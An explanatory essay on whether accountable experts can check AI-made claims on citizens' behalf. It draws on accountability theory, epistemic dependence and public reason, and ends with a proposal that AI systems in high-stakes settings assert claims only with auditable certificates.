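# Can accountable experts check AI claims on citizens' behalf?

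## What does it mean for a justification to be open to citizens?

In delegated inspection, experts examine the grounds for a claim on behalf of citizens who do not do so themselves. National audit offices do this for public accounts, and food inspectors do it for restaurant kitchens. Delegated inspection matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because an AI system can make claims about a person or a public event faster than anyone can check them, and few of the people affected could follow how the system produced them. Whether expert inspection gives those people what a public body owes them is a question for political philosophy and the theory of knowledge as well as for administrators.

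For example, a claimant tells a benefits office that she earns 900 euros a month. An AI system compares her declaration with payroll returns and bank deposits, estimates her income at 1,400 euros, and flags the declared income to a caseworker as false. The office suspends her payments, and she asks why.

### Four demands

She could be asking for any of four things.

The most demanding form of openness is re-derivation, which means that every citizen, including the claimant, can work through the whole justification from the evidence to the conclusion. Here, a citizen would take the payroll returns and the deposits, repeat the matching to the claimant and the income estimate, and arrive at "false" without relying on anyone's word. This demand draws on the tradition of public reason, which holds that political power needs grounds that the people subject to it can accept.

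Every citizen can inspect the grounds offered (the list of records, the rule and a description of the estimate) without reproducing all the work behind them. The claimant might notice that one payroll return comes from a town where she has never worked, even if she doesn't understand the software.

Contestation means that anyone affected by the claim can challenge the evidence, the reasoning or the standard. Someone must answer the challenge with more than a form letter, and the challenge must be able to change the result.

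Under delegated inspection, accountable experts examine the grounds on everyone's behalf. For example, a team from the audit office tests the matching software on a sample of files and publishes its findings, but the claimant never opens her own file.

An office can meet one of these demands and fail the others. It might show the claimant her file but offer no appeal, or let her appeal without seeing the file, so she has to guess what she is answering. She might even recalculate the result and find a mistake in the arithmetic, but have no one who is obliged to listen. The audit team may be right to approve software that generally works well, even though her file contains one of its rare bad matches.

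The demands also can't simply be ranked from strong to weak. If every citizen may inspect the grounds for a decision, a claimant's neighbours may read her bank statements. Michael Jülich's *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026), a philosophical paper on when a machine may present a contested claim as settled, allows inspection to range from direct public access to institutional review under due-process and confidentiality limits. Because of privacy, some delegation would make sense even if every citizen were a trained statistician. But the claimant knows things that no expert knows. If the extra deposits came from a sister repaying a loan, an expert panel that never hears from the claimant may well miss this, however well it understands the software.

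### Warrant, truth and reliability

All four demands concern the system's warrant, the grounds that entitle a speaker or a system to assert a claim. Warrant is distinct from truth. If the claimant does have undeclared cash earnings, but the system reached that result by matching her to another woman's payroll return, the report is true but the system had no warrant for it. If the return is hers but the employer typed 1,400 instead of 900, the report is false, though the office may have adequate grounds for it under its own rules until someone corrects the return.

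Jülich builds this distinction into his notation. He writes φ for a claim about the world, such as "she earned more than she declared". W(φ) means that the system may treat φ as settled under a standard S and a threshold τ, given the public record at time t. Because the warrant depends on the record at that time, it lapses when the employer corrects the return, even though neither her past earnings nor the model has changed. In an earlier version of the paper, Jülich places this requirement closer to accounts on which a speaker needs justification than to Williamson's rule that one should assert only what one knows. He requires the system to exhibit grounds that meet the public standard, so he doesn't need to settle whether it "knows" anything.

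Reliability is different again, because it describes how a process performs over many cases. If 95 of every 100 such reports are correct, an office that acts on 10,000 reports a year makes about 500 false accusations, and the 95 per cent figure gives none of those people anything to reply to.

People do rely on track records all the time. A shopper accepts the reading on a grocer's scale without asking for its grounds. But a shopper who doubts the reading can put the bag on another scale, and inspectors test scales against known weights, while the claimant has no comparable way to check the verdict. In the earlier version, Jülich also argues that fluent, authoritative verdicts are politically dangerous because they invite people to absorb an answer passively. He thinks this is true even when the verdicts are well calibrated, meaning that the system's stated confidence matches how often it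 is right.

He still allows appeals to reliability, however. A calibration guarantee may count among the grounds for a claim if the declared rules specify a sound inference from the guarantee to that claim. The benefits office would have to state how low the error rate must be, and among which people, before a match counts as evidence against any one of them. The claimant could then challenge the error rate itself, for example by pointing out that the tests covered salaried staff, while she works irregular shifts.

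### What makes a standard shared

Evidence counts for or against a claim only under some rule. A declared standard is a published rule for what evidence counts and how much of it the office needs. Suppose the benefits office treats a declaration as false when the recorded income exceeds it by more than 10 per cent for three months running. The claimant could accept every figure in her file and still ask why the threshold is 10 per cent. Jülich wants room for this kind of challenge. He argues that mathematics alone cannot set a threshold, and that institutions must set it through legal, democratic or specialist processes. The institutions, not the machine, must then defend it.

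A standard is shared when the office publishes it, applies it equally to everyone, and keeps it open to revision. Publication lets a claimant find out in advance what would count against her, and lets an outside expert check the office's decisions against the standard instead of taking the office's word for them. Equal application lets one claimant cite another's case. If the office quietly used a 5 per cent line in some districts and a 10 per cent line in others, comparing files from different districts would prove nothing. Openness to revision means that people have a known way to get the rule changed, and that the office does more than restate the 10 per cent line when someone challenges it.

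Applying a rule equally is harder than it looks. A three-month test may suit people on fixed salaries but catch shift workers whose pay varies, even though the office applies the same wording to both groups. Jülich raises a related concern that groups the data represent poorly or measure badly may more often get no settled answer. He also concedes that a system can comply fully with a declared standard whose legitimacy remains an open question. Publishing a bad rule is a real gain because it makes the rule easier to challenge, but someone still has to change it.

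### What makes an expert accountable

Delegated inspection depends on the experts being accountable, so accountability needs a definition strict enough that an institution can fail to meet it. The political scientist Mark Bovens proposed one in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), where he asked how to tell whether the European Union suffers from accountability deficits. He thought the term had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", so he defined it narrowly as a social relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a minister, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify his or her conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

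Theorists had disputed whether the last element belongs in the definition. Bovens sided with those who include it, because the possibility of sanctions, even if nobody ever imposes one, distinguishes answering to someone from merely giving them information. He chose the broader word "consequences" because ombudsmen in many countries secure redress without any formal power to punish. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit chamber can expose waste, and parliament can then put pressure on the minister, who puts pressure on the agency.

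The statistician who inspected the benefits software is an accountable actor if, say, a parliamentary committee can call her in, make her explain why she tested 200 files and not 2,000, reject her explanation, and ensure that consequences follow, such as a repeat inspection, a reprimand or the loss of her mandate. If she sends her report to the office and the office files it, she has only informed the office. Publishing the report on a website would not be enough on its own to make her accountable, because on Bovens's account transparency gives a forum material but does not necessarily involve scrutiny by any particular forum.

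The same test shows why a credential is not enough. A doctorate in statistics is evidence that she was competent when she earned it, but it doesn't oblige her to explain this inspection to anyone. Some credentials come with membership in a professional body that can hold its members to account. Bovens describes professional bodies that set codes binding on all their members, monitor practice through peer review, and call individual physicians before disciplinary tribunals after medical errors. In those cases the accountability comes from the code and the tribunal, not from the credential itself.

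Whether reputation makes an expert accountable is less clear. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates accountability as a virtue, a quality that people praise in an official or organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can call an actor to account. A good reputation is at best a sign of the virtue. Yet damage to a reputation can be one of the consequences that the mechanism needs. Bovens cites Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner whose public image and career collapsed amid publicity about allegations of nepotism. But an expert's reputation lacks the rest of the relationship between actor and forum, because the general public has no fixed membership, no occasion to put questions, and no agreed way to reach a judgement. Bovens has the same doubt about much of what people call accountability to civil society, where the possibility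 of judgement and sanction is often missing.

His definition leaves open two questions that matter here. One is who the forum should be. It need not be the party the actor works for, so a statistician who answers only to other statisticians meets all the conditions, even if the claimant has no part in the forum. Bovens does describe an arrangement that reaches citizens, at least on paper. In parliamentary systems, public servants answer to ministers, ministers to parliament, and members of parliament to voters at elections. Ministers and parliament are each a forum for those below them and an actor before those above. An inspector in such a chain answers to the claimant, but only through several intermediaries and at elections every few years, when the benefits software is one of many issues that could affect the claimant's vote.

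It is also unclear who the actor is, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. One firm may have built the matching step and another the income estimate, a ministry may have chosen the 10 per cent line, and a caseworker may have pressed the button. A forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, its head, any member at random, or each individual in proportion to what he or she did. Bovens finds the last option morally far more adequate, though outsiders often find it particularly hard to work out who contributed what. Inspection teams raise the same problem because several people contribute to their work.

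### Where the question arises in AI governance

Researchers who study algorithmic systems have largely adopted Bovens's definition. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies it to machine learning and reports that its proponents consider transparency and explainability necessary but not sufficient for accountability. *Accountability Capture* (2025) makes a similar point about record-keeping, stating that records of almost any kind can support accountability if they help someone give an account to a forum. The benefits office may log every match its system makes, but the logs will help the claimant only if someone entitled to ask questions reads them.

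The literature disagrees about whether the claimant belongs to the forum. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* includes her, since it holds that a person harmed by blameworthy action almost always has standing to demand explanations. But she may need the explanation to learn whether anyone was to blame. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) places her outside the forum. It expands Bovens's pair of actor and forum into a triangle of actors (a system's developers or operators), forums (regulators) and publics, often with courts as arbiters, and examines the barriers publics face when they demand changes. In this triangle, a regulator's experts belong to the forum and question the actors. When inspection is delegated to those experts, we also need to ask whom they answer to.

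Jülich's paper shows how easily that question can be overlooked. In the March 2026 version, machine claims were to be "human-followable", defined as "publicly checkable or auditable under shared standards (including via delegated expertise)". The parenthesis lets a claim count as followable by humans when only a few specialists have followed it. In the November 2026 version, citizens must be able to contest the grounds "directly or through accountable institutions". This is better because it covers contesting as well as checking and replaces expertise with accountability, but it keeps the "or". An appendix to an earlier version, which outlines the minimum procedure for a challenge, is similarly loose about who can start one, naming affected parties "and/or" authorised auditors. Read literally, that would allow a scheme in which the auditors may object but the benefits claimant may not.

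Jülich acknowledges that his proposal depends on institutions whose integrity it cannot guarantee. If special interests have captured the body that makes a finding, the finding may still qualify under the declared standard, and a right to challenge it will not by itself reveal the capture. But he does not explain in detail, in the main text of either version, when delegation is legitimate: who may appoint the experts, whether they must answer to the claimant or only to the office that accused her, and whether she can still challenge the result herself once they have approved it.

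## Must each citizen be able to work through the justification personally?

There is a serious argument that the state owes every citizen the ability to re-derive every claim a public body acts on, even though hardly anyone thinks this is practicable. If the argument is right, having experts inspect claims on citizens' behalf is at best a poor substitute.

### The case for re-derivation

The benefits claimant can ignore a neighbour who thinks she is lying about her income, but if the benefits office thinks so, she loses her rent money. Because the state has this power, public reason liberalism, the tradition behind the demand for re-derivation, requires that a law or policy be justifiable to each person subject to it, as Gabriele Badano and Matteo Bonotti (2019) write in *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement*. Justifying it to the majority, or to the people who know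 most about the subject, isn't enough.

Suppose the office answers the claimant's question with forty pages of matching statistics. She can't follow them, but she gives in because they come from the office. She would have given in just as readily to forty pages that supported a different figure, just as a soldier would obey the opposite order from the same officer. So a reason she can't assess works on her like a command, however good the statistics are.

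On this view, showing a citizen part of the case isn't enough, because she still takes someone's word for every step she hasn't worked through, and any of those steps may contain the mistake or the lie. Equality also matters, since if only some citizens can assess the grounds, they decide in practice what the rest must accept. The view rests on an ideal that Immanuel Kant summed up in the maxim "think for oneself". The philosopher John Hardwig, in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), rejects this ideal as romantic, but he fairly states the worry behind it, that a person who suspends her own judgement can't be sure she is informed and not misinformed.

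This is a good argument against an office that says only "the system flagged you". It proves less about experts in general, because a person can have reasons for accepting a result she can't assess herself. A patient accepts a blood test without checking the chemistry, but she wouldn't accept the same figures from a stranger, and she would stop accepting them if she learned that the laboratory had mixed up its samples. She is responding to reasons about the laboratory rather than about her blood.

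### How ninety-nine physicists know one thing

Hardwig thinks that reasons to trust a source can make a belief rational. In his formula, B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. B's reasons are evidence that A knows what she is talking about, but Hardwig insists that they are not evidence for p. For example, the case that smoking causes lung cancer did not get stronger when B found out that researchers had evidence for it. Yet if we call B's belief irrational, we must say the same of most beliefs in any complex society, and conclude that people become less rational as their society's knowledge grows.

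Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors on how readily high-energy photons produce charmed particles, which are short-lived subatomic particles. William Bugg, a co-author, described the work to Hardwig. Making the equipment and improving the Stanford Linear Accelerator took about 50 person-years. Some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. After that, the team split into five regional groups, which looked through more than two million photographs, took measurements on 300,000 interesting events, and found 47 that showed charm. The West Coast group alone spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of the data.

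No author could have re-derived this result alone. Hardwig lists at least 160 person-years of labour, and Bugg expected another group to find a considerably better technique within three years, so a physicist working alone would have produced an obsolete number. Skill was as much of an obstacle as time. The authors were all experimentalists, who couldn't have made the theoretical revisions the result might require. Most theorists couldn't have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment. Many of the authors wouldn't even know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper.

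An audit of the benefits software would have the same structure on a smaller scale. Suppose the audit office finds that the software flags honest shift workers three times as often as honest salaried staff, after adjusting for earnings, district and number of employers. Field officers phoned employers and established what the people in the sample earned. An analyst relied on those figures to work out which flags were wrong. A survey specialist estimated how closely the sample resembled claimants in general. A statistician took the analyst's list and the specialist's weights on trust and calculated the ratio. The head of the audit office relied on the statistician and signed the report.

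Hardwig describes an abstract chain of this form and asks whether anyone in it knows the conclusion. He offers two possible answers and lets the reader choose. One is that the statistician and the head of the office know the ratio "vicariously", without possessing all the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it. The other is that only the community knows it, so the head may say "we know" but not "I know". Anyone who rejects both answers would have to say that most scientific research never produces knowledge.

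Hardwig also argues that relying on others can be more rational than thinking for oneself. He grants that he could do without some experts, and perhaps, with enough talent, any particular one, but he could not do without them all. Someone who tried would end up with beliefs that were "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". So a patient should not make her own diagnosis, even after reading up on her problem. She may raise objections, and one may be devastating, but only people with the doctor's training can judge that. Hardwig does allow that a layperson may rationally refuse to defer if she can show that the expert is lying, has a stake in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. Where experts disagree and she can't rank them, she should suspend belief, or admit that whatever she believes has no rational basis.

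This is a strong argument about belief, but the claimant's complaint is only partly about belief. She might think the audit is right and still object to an office making binding decisions about her on grounds she can't examine. Hardwig concedes that our reliance on trust threatens individual autonomy, equality and democracy, but he leaves the matter for another occasion.

His argument also does not always favour the official. The claimant holds the evidence about where the extra deposits came from, so by his reasoning the auditors should defer to her on that question, unless her stake in the answer gives them reason to ask for bank records too.

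### Someone must still hold the evidence

Hardwig adds the condition that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence, because nobody can establish a claim by finding out what other people believe about it. Institutions can violate this condition without noticing. The ministry may trust the software because the vendor vouches for it, the vendor may cite the audit office, and the audit office may have relied on the ministry's assurances. Each can name a respectable source, but none of them has examined the evidence. Citizens who trust the audit office don't add any evidence either, however many of them there are.

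No one person needs to hold all the evidence. In the physics experiment it was spread across dozens of people, but each part of the work had people who had done it and could explain it. An institution that relies on divided labour therefore has to make sure that every step has such a person and that others can find them. If the engineer who tuned the income estimate has left the vendor and kept no notes, nobody can explain why the software put the claimant's income at 1,400 euros. Auditors could gather their own evidence by testing the estimate on a sample of files, but that evidence would support a different claim, about how often the estimate is right.

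### What makes a reason public

Political philosophers have asked which reasons may count when a public body justifies a decision to everyone. Most public reason liberals accept an accessibility requirement, under which public reasons must be open to criticism and evaluation by reasonable people. Much of the recent debate about this requirement is a response to Kevin Vallier's *Against Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement* (2011).

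The debate turns on a distinction between reasons and evaluative standards. A reason is a consideration in favour of doing something. An evaluative standard is a norm for judging whether someone holds a reason justifiably, and such norms include moral values as well as rules for gathering evidence and drawing inferences. A person holds a reason justifiably if she makes no gross error in reaching it, such as overlooking a counterexample to a generalisation. Badano and Bonotti take from Vallier a classification of three kinds of reason:

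- A reason is **intelligible** if other people can see that the person who offers it holds it justifiably by her own standards.
- A reason is **accessible** if she holds it justifiably by standards that everyone shares, even if some people reject the reason itself.
- A reason is **shareable** if everyone regards it as justified for every member of the public, so that each could affirm it as her own.

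A councillor might cite the audit's finding about shift workers as a reason to stop suspending their payments based on a flag alone. If public reasons must be shareable, one reasonable dissenter can block that reason. A statistician might accept the data but reject the auditors' adjustment for the number of employers, and put the ratio nearer to two. The councillor could then use neither figure. Vallier concludes, as do Badano and Bonotti, that this standard would leave public bodies with hardly any reasons. Better information wouldn't help much, because well-informed people of good will still weigh complex evidence differently.

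The finding is accessible if the auditors reached it without gross error by rules of inquiry that citizens share, such as drawing a fair sample and comparing like with like. The dissenting statistician can grant this, and her own figure is accessible too. Whether both count as accessible depends on how specific the shared rules have to be. Badano and Bonotti borrow the philosopher Gerald Gaus's warning that if citizens who had the same facts also had to agree on the exact weight of every consideration, they would have nothing left to disagree about, and accessible reasons would be the same as shareable ones. They therefore look for agreement at a fairly abstract level.

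If public reasons need only be intelligible, the finding easily qualifies. So does the reason of a second councillor, who opposes the suspensions because scripture forbids condemning anyone on the word of a single witness. Vallier welcomes this, since on his view citizens may support or oppose a law for entirely different reasons and by different standards. Badano and Bonotti reply that if a reason is justified only by its holder's own standards, the public has only confirmed that the reason is private. A reviewer of Vallier's later book, *Liberal Politics and Public Faith*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thought Vallier had described a different liberal project and had not directly challenged the older one.

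Of these definitions, shareability comes closest to the claimant's demand for reasons she can treat as her own, but none of them requires her to redo the auditors' work. If Hardwig is right that testimony can justify a belief, the claimant could affirm the finding as her own reason while relying on the auditors for the figures.

### Is scientific method common ground?

The finding is accessible only if citizens share the standards behind it. John Rawls, whose account of public reason is the most influential, allowed citizens to appeal to "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial". He thought that values such as equality of opportunity cannot be applied without common guidelines of inquiry. But his wording requires conclusions as well as methods to be uncontroversial. On a strict reading, the councillor could still cite sampling theory but not the ratio, once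 the dissenting statistician had published hers. Badano and Bonotti think that Rawls comes too close to shareability here. Rawls also kept elaborate economic theories of general equilibrium out of public reason if they are in dispute, and Badano and Bonotti point out that he doesn't make clear whether the problem is complexity or controversy. If complexity is the problem, the finding is excluded even if every statistician accepts it.

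Vallier objects from the other side that accessibility lets in far more than its defenders want, including many religious reasons. His main example, as Badano and Bonotti recount it, is natural theology, which tries to prove God's existence without appealing to revelation. Reasonable people may think the proofs fail but can't dismiss them out of hand, so the proofs seem to meet shared standards without gross error. If such arguments also support the reliability of the Bible or the Pope, a believer who relies on those sources has an accessible reason. Vallier extends this to ordinary priests because they are trained in theology.

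The point about priests should worry anyone who uses Hardwig's argument to defend experts. The believer trusts a priest, who trusts theologians, who have arguments. If a chain of trust can make the audit a public reason, it is not obvious why the believer's chain can't make a sermon one too.

Badano and Bonotti answer by amending the definition so that citizens must not only share a standard but also agree about which subjects it applies to. Kant, Kierkegaard and many agnostics deny that conceptual analysis can tell us anything about God, so natural theology lacks common ground even if everyone uses conceptual analysis elsewhere. By contrast, hardly anyone denies that scientific methods can teach us about the climate. Badano and Bonotti accept that the amended test also excludes much of philosophy.

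The amendment separates the audit from the sermon, but it also allows the claimant to object. She may agree that statistics can measure how often the software goes wrong, but deny that a rate observed in other people may count as evidence against her. That dispute is about where a standard applies, so the office can't treat this use of statistics as common ground just because everyone respects statistics.

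In a 2016 paper that Badano and Bonotti discuss, Karin Jønch-Clausen and Klemens Kappel argue that citizens must be able to know and accept their society's basic political principles and structure, which therefore cannot rest on reasoning that is "tremendously elaborate or complex". They think scientific arguments fail this condition. If they are right, scientific method isn't common ground unless people can follow it as well as respect it. But their condition concerns a society's basic principles, and a decision about benefits software is far less basic. It may be reasonable to demand that everyone can follow the case for equal treatment, but not an audit of whether people receive it.

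Badano and Bonotti reply more generally that a scientific reason is accessible "in principle", a term they take from Christopher Eberle, even though specialisation leaves outsiders unable to judge how well experts have applied their methods. Any citizen with normal abilities could have learned to follow the subject if she had devoted her time and energy to it. She need not have been able to do original research. Badano and Bonotti do not credit citizens with information that nobody could have collected. A lawyer alive today could have studied Einstein's physics, but it would be absurd to ascribe reasons from it to Newton.

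Hardwig's own experience makes this look optimistic. After what he calls a "desperate and losing struggle" with first-year calculus, he doubted that he could possess the evidence for relativity, however much time he gave it, and he couldn't read the relevant books and articles. Either Hardwig, a professional philosopher, falls below the normal range here, or Badano and Bonotti mean a looser kind of understanding than the ability to read the literature.

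They also offer little evidence that citizens share the standards of science. They find it hard to imagine anyone who thinks the climate can't be analyzed scientifically, and they cite the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt, who says that almost no one denies that science is a source of truth. This is plausible for science in general, but someone who has just lost her payments may feel differently about a ministry's statistics.

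Even if the reply succeeds, it shows only that the claimant could have understood the audit if she had led a different life. That distinguishes the audit from a revelation or a trade secret, but it doesn't help her assess the audit now.

### When experts must explain themselves to everyone

Auditors could close the gap by justifying every decision in terms that any claimant can follow, but C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022) that requiring this would make experts worse at their work. He starts from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's remark, in her 2002 BBC lectures, that people who know the public will see everything they write may massage the truth. Nguyen thinks such scrutiny can do further damage by changing what experts do.

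He argues that transparency towards the public requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts. But many of their actual reasons are inaccessible to non-experts, because some take training to assess and others rest on trained perception, as when a skilled paediatrician sees at a glance that a baby is ill. Experts therefore come under pressure to offer different reasons, and this pressure distorts both what they say and what they do.

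The distortion comes in degrees, as one of Nguyen's cases shows. The US National Endowment for the Arts faced complaints in Congress that the plays it supported had done badly at the box office. An arts funder in this position might keep choosing plays for their merit but invent other reasons for the record, which Nguyen calls deception. This is hard to keep up when outsiders can check ticket sales. The funder might then choose on merit, but only among plays that will sell (limitation). Or it might choose plays because they will sell (guidance), at which point it no longer uses its expertise to decide.

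Another case comes from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who studied the US State Department's reports on human trafficking. The reports measure a country's progress against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions. A government that reduces trafficking by reducing poverty will have fewer traffickers to convict, so the reports will show it failing even though trafficking has fallen.

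An auditor under similar pressure might test only what she can explain in a paragraph, such as whether the software adds up payslips correctly. She would be tempted to drop the comparison of shift workers with salaried staff, which needs a weighted sample and several adjustments. The shift workers could then all follow her report, but it would miss what was happening to them.

Nguyen deliberately chooses the starkest cases, in which outsiders judge experts by a crude measure. These cases are good evidence against forced simplification, but much weaker evidence about what happens when an audit office publishes its full methods and lets rival statisticians challenge them. Nguyen distinguishes openness to other experts from openness to the general public, and thinks surveillance by experts is gentler, though still not harmless. He still considers public transparency often reasonable and sometimes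 necessary, because non-experts find it very hard to tell corruption from subtle judgement. In some fields they can also judge the results, since anyone can see whether a bridge has fallen down.

He thinks transparency is particularly justified for COMPAS, an algorithmic system that predicts whether offenders will reoffend and recommends sentences. Its developers had to decide whether to use data on social and economic status, which makes the predictions more accurate but is likely to mean longer sentences for poorer people. They were choosing between conceptions of fairness, and machine learning experts are not experts in fairness. The same is true of the benefits office's 10 per cent line and the number of false accusations it will accept.

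His defence of trained intuition doesn't apply to every official either. A paediatrician may have to act on a glance because the baby can't wait, but a caseworker who senses that a claimant is lying can look for records, and the office's declared standard specifies which ones count.

Nguyen also points out that some reasons have their full force only for people who have shared an experience, which counts against leaving everything to experts. He describes university administrators who minimally understood why a support programme for LGBTQ+ students wanted spaces reserved for those students, but gave the reasons far less weight than the staff did. Auditors on comfortable salaries may likewise record that a suspended payment "causes hardship" and underrate what this means to someone whose rent is due on Friday. Appointing expert regulators does not solve the problem, because the public must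 then trust the regulators or make them explain themselves in turn. The closer the regulators are to the people they oversee, the less reason the public has to trust them.

### What remains of the demand

A justification cannot depend on every citizen reworking it personally. Even the physicists did not all do that for their own paper. But citizens should be free to try. A claimant who wants to rework the audit, or a journalist who wants to do it for her, should be able to get the method and, where privacy permits, the data. The idea that justifications should be accessible in principle gives this some support, because no amount of study would let a citizen assess a matching rule that the vendor keeps secret.

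More of the worry about commands remains. The forty pages were a problem because the claimant would have accepted whatever they concluded. The office can change that without teaching her statistics. It owes her the payroll returns and deposits in a form she can check, and a statement of the rule plain enough for her to dispute.

For the technical steps in between, she needs the kind of reasons the patient has for relying on the laboratory. She should be able to find out who examined the software, what they tested, and what would make them withdraw their approval. Each step also needs someone who holds the evidence and has to answer questions about it. It is hard to tell whether she should rely on these people, and the political theorist Cristina Lafont argues that citizens who defer blindly to experts no longer govern themselves.

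A few of the physicists drafted the paper, and the team then met to argue about the techniques for analysing the data. None of them could have redone the experiment, so they relied on one another, but they could question the people who had done each part before the paper was published under their names. The claimant can't redo the audit either, and so far nobody has given her a chance to question it.

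## What must an AI system show before it asserts something?

If the software had been required to show its grounds before calling her declaration false, the claimant would have had something to question. Jülich proposes that in high-stakes settings, an AI system may assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a certificate, a record of its grounds that auditors can check and the public can contest. Otherwise, it must answer "Undetermined". He counts a setting as high-stakes if the answers can affect public debate or someone's legal status, health, liberty or similar interests. The rule would apply to a benefits office or an election chatbot, but not to a film recommendation.

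The idea comes from intuitionism, a philosophy of mathematics founded by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that nobody may assert a mathematical statement until someone has constructed a proof of it. Most mathematicians accept that the digits of pi either contain a hundred sevens in a row or don't. An intuitionist won't assert even that until someone finds the sevens or proves that they can't occur. Jülich applies the same restraint to public evidence, but he doesn't ask for mathematical certainty, and he expects verdicts to change when new records come in.

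The system has three possible answers, Asserted, Denied and Undetermined, which describe what it is entitled to say. "Undetermined" means that the available grounds don't settle the matter under the office's declared standard. It doesn't mean that the claimant's income is a borderline case, or that the software estimates the odds at fifty-fifty.

### The certificate and the contract

The operator has to commit itself before the system answers anyone. Jülich calls this commitment the deployment contract. Slightly abbreviated, his formula for it is

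C = ⟨Σ, R, t_int, B, N; S, τ, t⟩

The symbols before the semicolon concern the computation. Σ is the range of cases the system may judge, R is the set of methods for producing and checking numerical results, and t_int is the version of the system that is running. B and N limit how much computing the system may use and how often it may refine an estimate. Those after the semicolon concern the public evidence. S is the declared standard, τ is the threshold or thresholds, and t is the state of the public record. The benefits office would have to declare, for instance, that the software judges only people with an employer (Σ), that it compares declarations with payroll returns over three months (S), that the threshold is 10 per cent (τ), and that it uses returns filed by 1 March (t).

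Each certificate then covers a single claim. It has eight fields, which might look like this in the claimant's case:

| Field | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The kind of grounds | Payroll records and an income estimate |
| Claim | The statement they support | Her recorded income exceeded her declaration by more than 10 per cent for three months running |
| Witness | The evidence or calculation that settles the claim | Three payroll returns and a range for her income |
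| Assumptions | What the reasoning takes for granted | Each payroll number belongs to one person |
| Scope | The cases the certificate covers | Employees with monthly pay |
| Record time | The state of the public record | Returns filed by 1 March |
| Configuration time | The version of the system | The software release in use that day |
| Provenance | Where the material came from | The employer's filing and the bank |

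The less obvious fields help an outsider find faults. If two women share a payroll number, the claimant's adviser can see from the list of assumptions where the reasoning fails.

A certificate is checkable if an auditor can run a procedure that confirms the calculation, the sources, the dates and the other fields. The system's own assurance is not enough, and a certificate fails if the operator withholds a required field. If the standard requires a search for contrary evidence, the certificate must include a record of it, so the office would have to show that it had looked for corrections from the employer.

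An adequate certificate must also fit the case. A payroll return for another woman of the same name may be genuine and pass every check on the document, but it has no bearing on the claimant. A certificate is forcing if its evidence settles the question under the declared rules. The claimant's own returns for two of the three months would be genuine and about her, but they couldn't establish an excess for three months running.

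The system may answer "Asserted" only if it has an adequate, forcing certificate for the claim and none against it. It may answer "Denied" only in the reverse case. If it has both kinds of certificate or neither, it must answer "Undetermined".

Adequacy also requires the contract to provide a way to contest the certificate. The contract must state who may ask for a re-examination, whether they may challenge the evidence, the standard, or the way the standard divides up the question, and how a successful challenge changes the recorded answer. This helps the claimant only if the contract lets her ask, which Jülich's main text doesn't guarantee.

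### The oil leases

Jülich's main example is a fictional scandal, loosely based on the Teapot Dome affair of the 1920s. A cabinet secretary named Brat Fable has leased federal oil reserves on generous terms, and oil executives are rumoured to have given him loans and gifts. Citizens ask a chatbot called Tooth Social whether he is guilty of serious corruption.

To assert corruption under the declared standard, the chatbot must identify a particular official act and a particular benefit, and establish every element below for that pair. It can't do so at first. Then a congressional committee publishes a report based on subpoenaed documents and sworn testimony.

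| Element | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| Fable held the office | Authenticated records | Authenticated records |
| He awarded the lease | Authenticated records | Authenticated records |
| He received the benefit | Incomplete documents | Subpoenaed transfer records |
| The lease was below market value | No sufficient valuation | Valuation from the subpoenaed documents |
| The benefit was worth at least 500,000 dollars | 300,000 to 800,000 dollars | 760,000 to 840,000 dollars |
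| He received it in exchange for the lease | No official finding | The committee's finding |

The ranges show how a certificate deals with uncertain numbers. If a certified range runs from ℓ to u and the threshold is τ, the benefit meets the threshold when ℓ ≥ τ and falls short of it when u < τ. Otherwise the range doesn't settle the question. An ordinary system might take the midpoint of the earlier range, 550,000 dollars, and say that the benefit was large enough. Under Jülich's rule the chatbot can't do that, because the records are still compatible with a benefit of 300,000 dollars. After the report, even the lowest possible value is well above the threshold.

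The top of the range has risen from 800,000 to 840,000 dollars because the subpoenaed records are new evidence, so the calculation starts again. New records can overturn any answer. While the record stays the same, further calculation should only narrow a range. If the ranges are also sound, it can settle an open comparison but never reverse a settled one.

If the committee had released the bank transfers but made no finding about an exchange, the chatbot would still have had to answer "Undetermined", even with at least 760,000 dollars traced to Fable. Authenticating the report proves that it came from the committee, but the finding is in prose, so the chatbot may have misread it. Someone other than the model that extracted the finding must confirm that it concerns this official, this lease and this payment, unless the committee issues its findings in a structured form that makes this clear.

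Denying the claim against Fable is harder than asserting it, because one corrupt exchange is enough to assert it, but the chatbot must rule out every exchange that the standard would count before denying it. Even if a court found that one loan had nothing to do with the leases, a gift could still have bought them. In an earlier version of the paper, *Upholding Epistemic Agency* (2026), a single score decided the whole allegation, and a certified range of 0.12 to 0.29 was low enough for the chatbot to deny it. The later version is more accurate about what a low score can prove, but it may leave an innocent secretary labeled "Undetermined" for years.

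### Where to take a complaint

Jülich imagines a citizen who, after the chatbot has asserted corruption, accepts the committee's finding but asks who set the threshold at 500,000 dollars, and on what grounds. An auditor can rerun the calculation for a citizen who doubts the range, but that won't answer this question. Citizens who object to the threshold, think the list of elements leaves something out, or doubt that a committee's finding should count as evidence at all have to use legal and political procedures.

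Citizens lose little by letting experts rerun the calculation, because it has a right answer and a second auditor can repeat it. If citizens also let experts set the threshold, the experts decide how much a politician may take before it counts as serious. Skill in valuation doesn't qualify anyone to make that choice, so Nguyen's point about COMPAS applies here.

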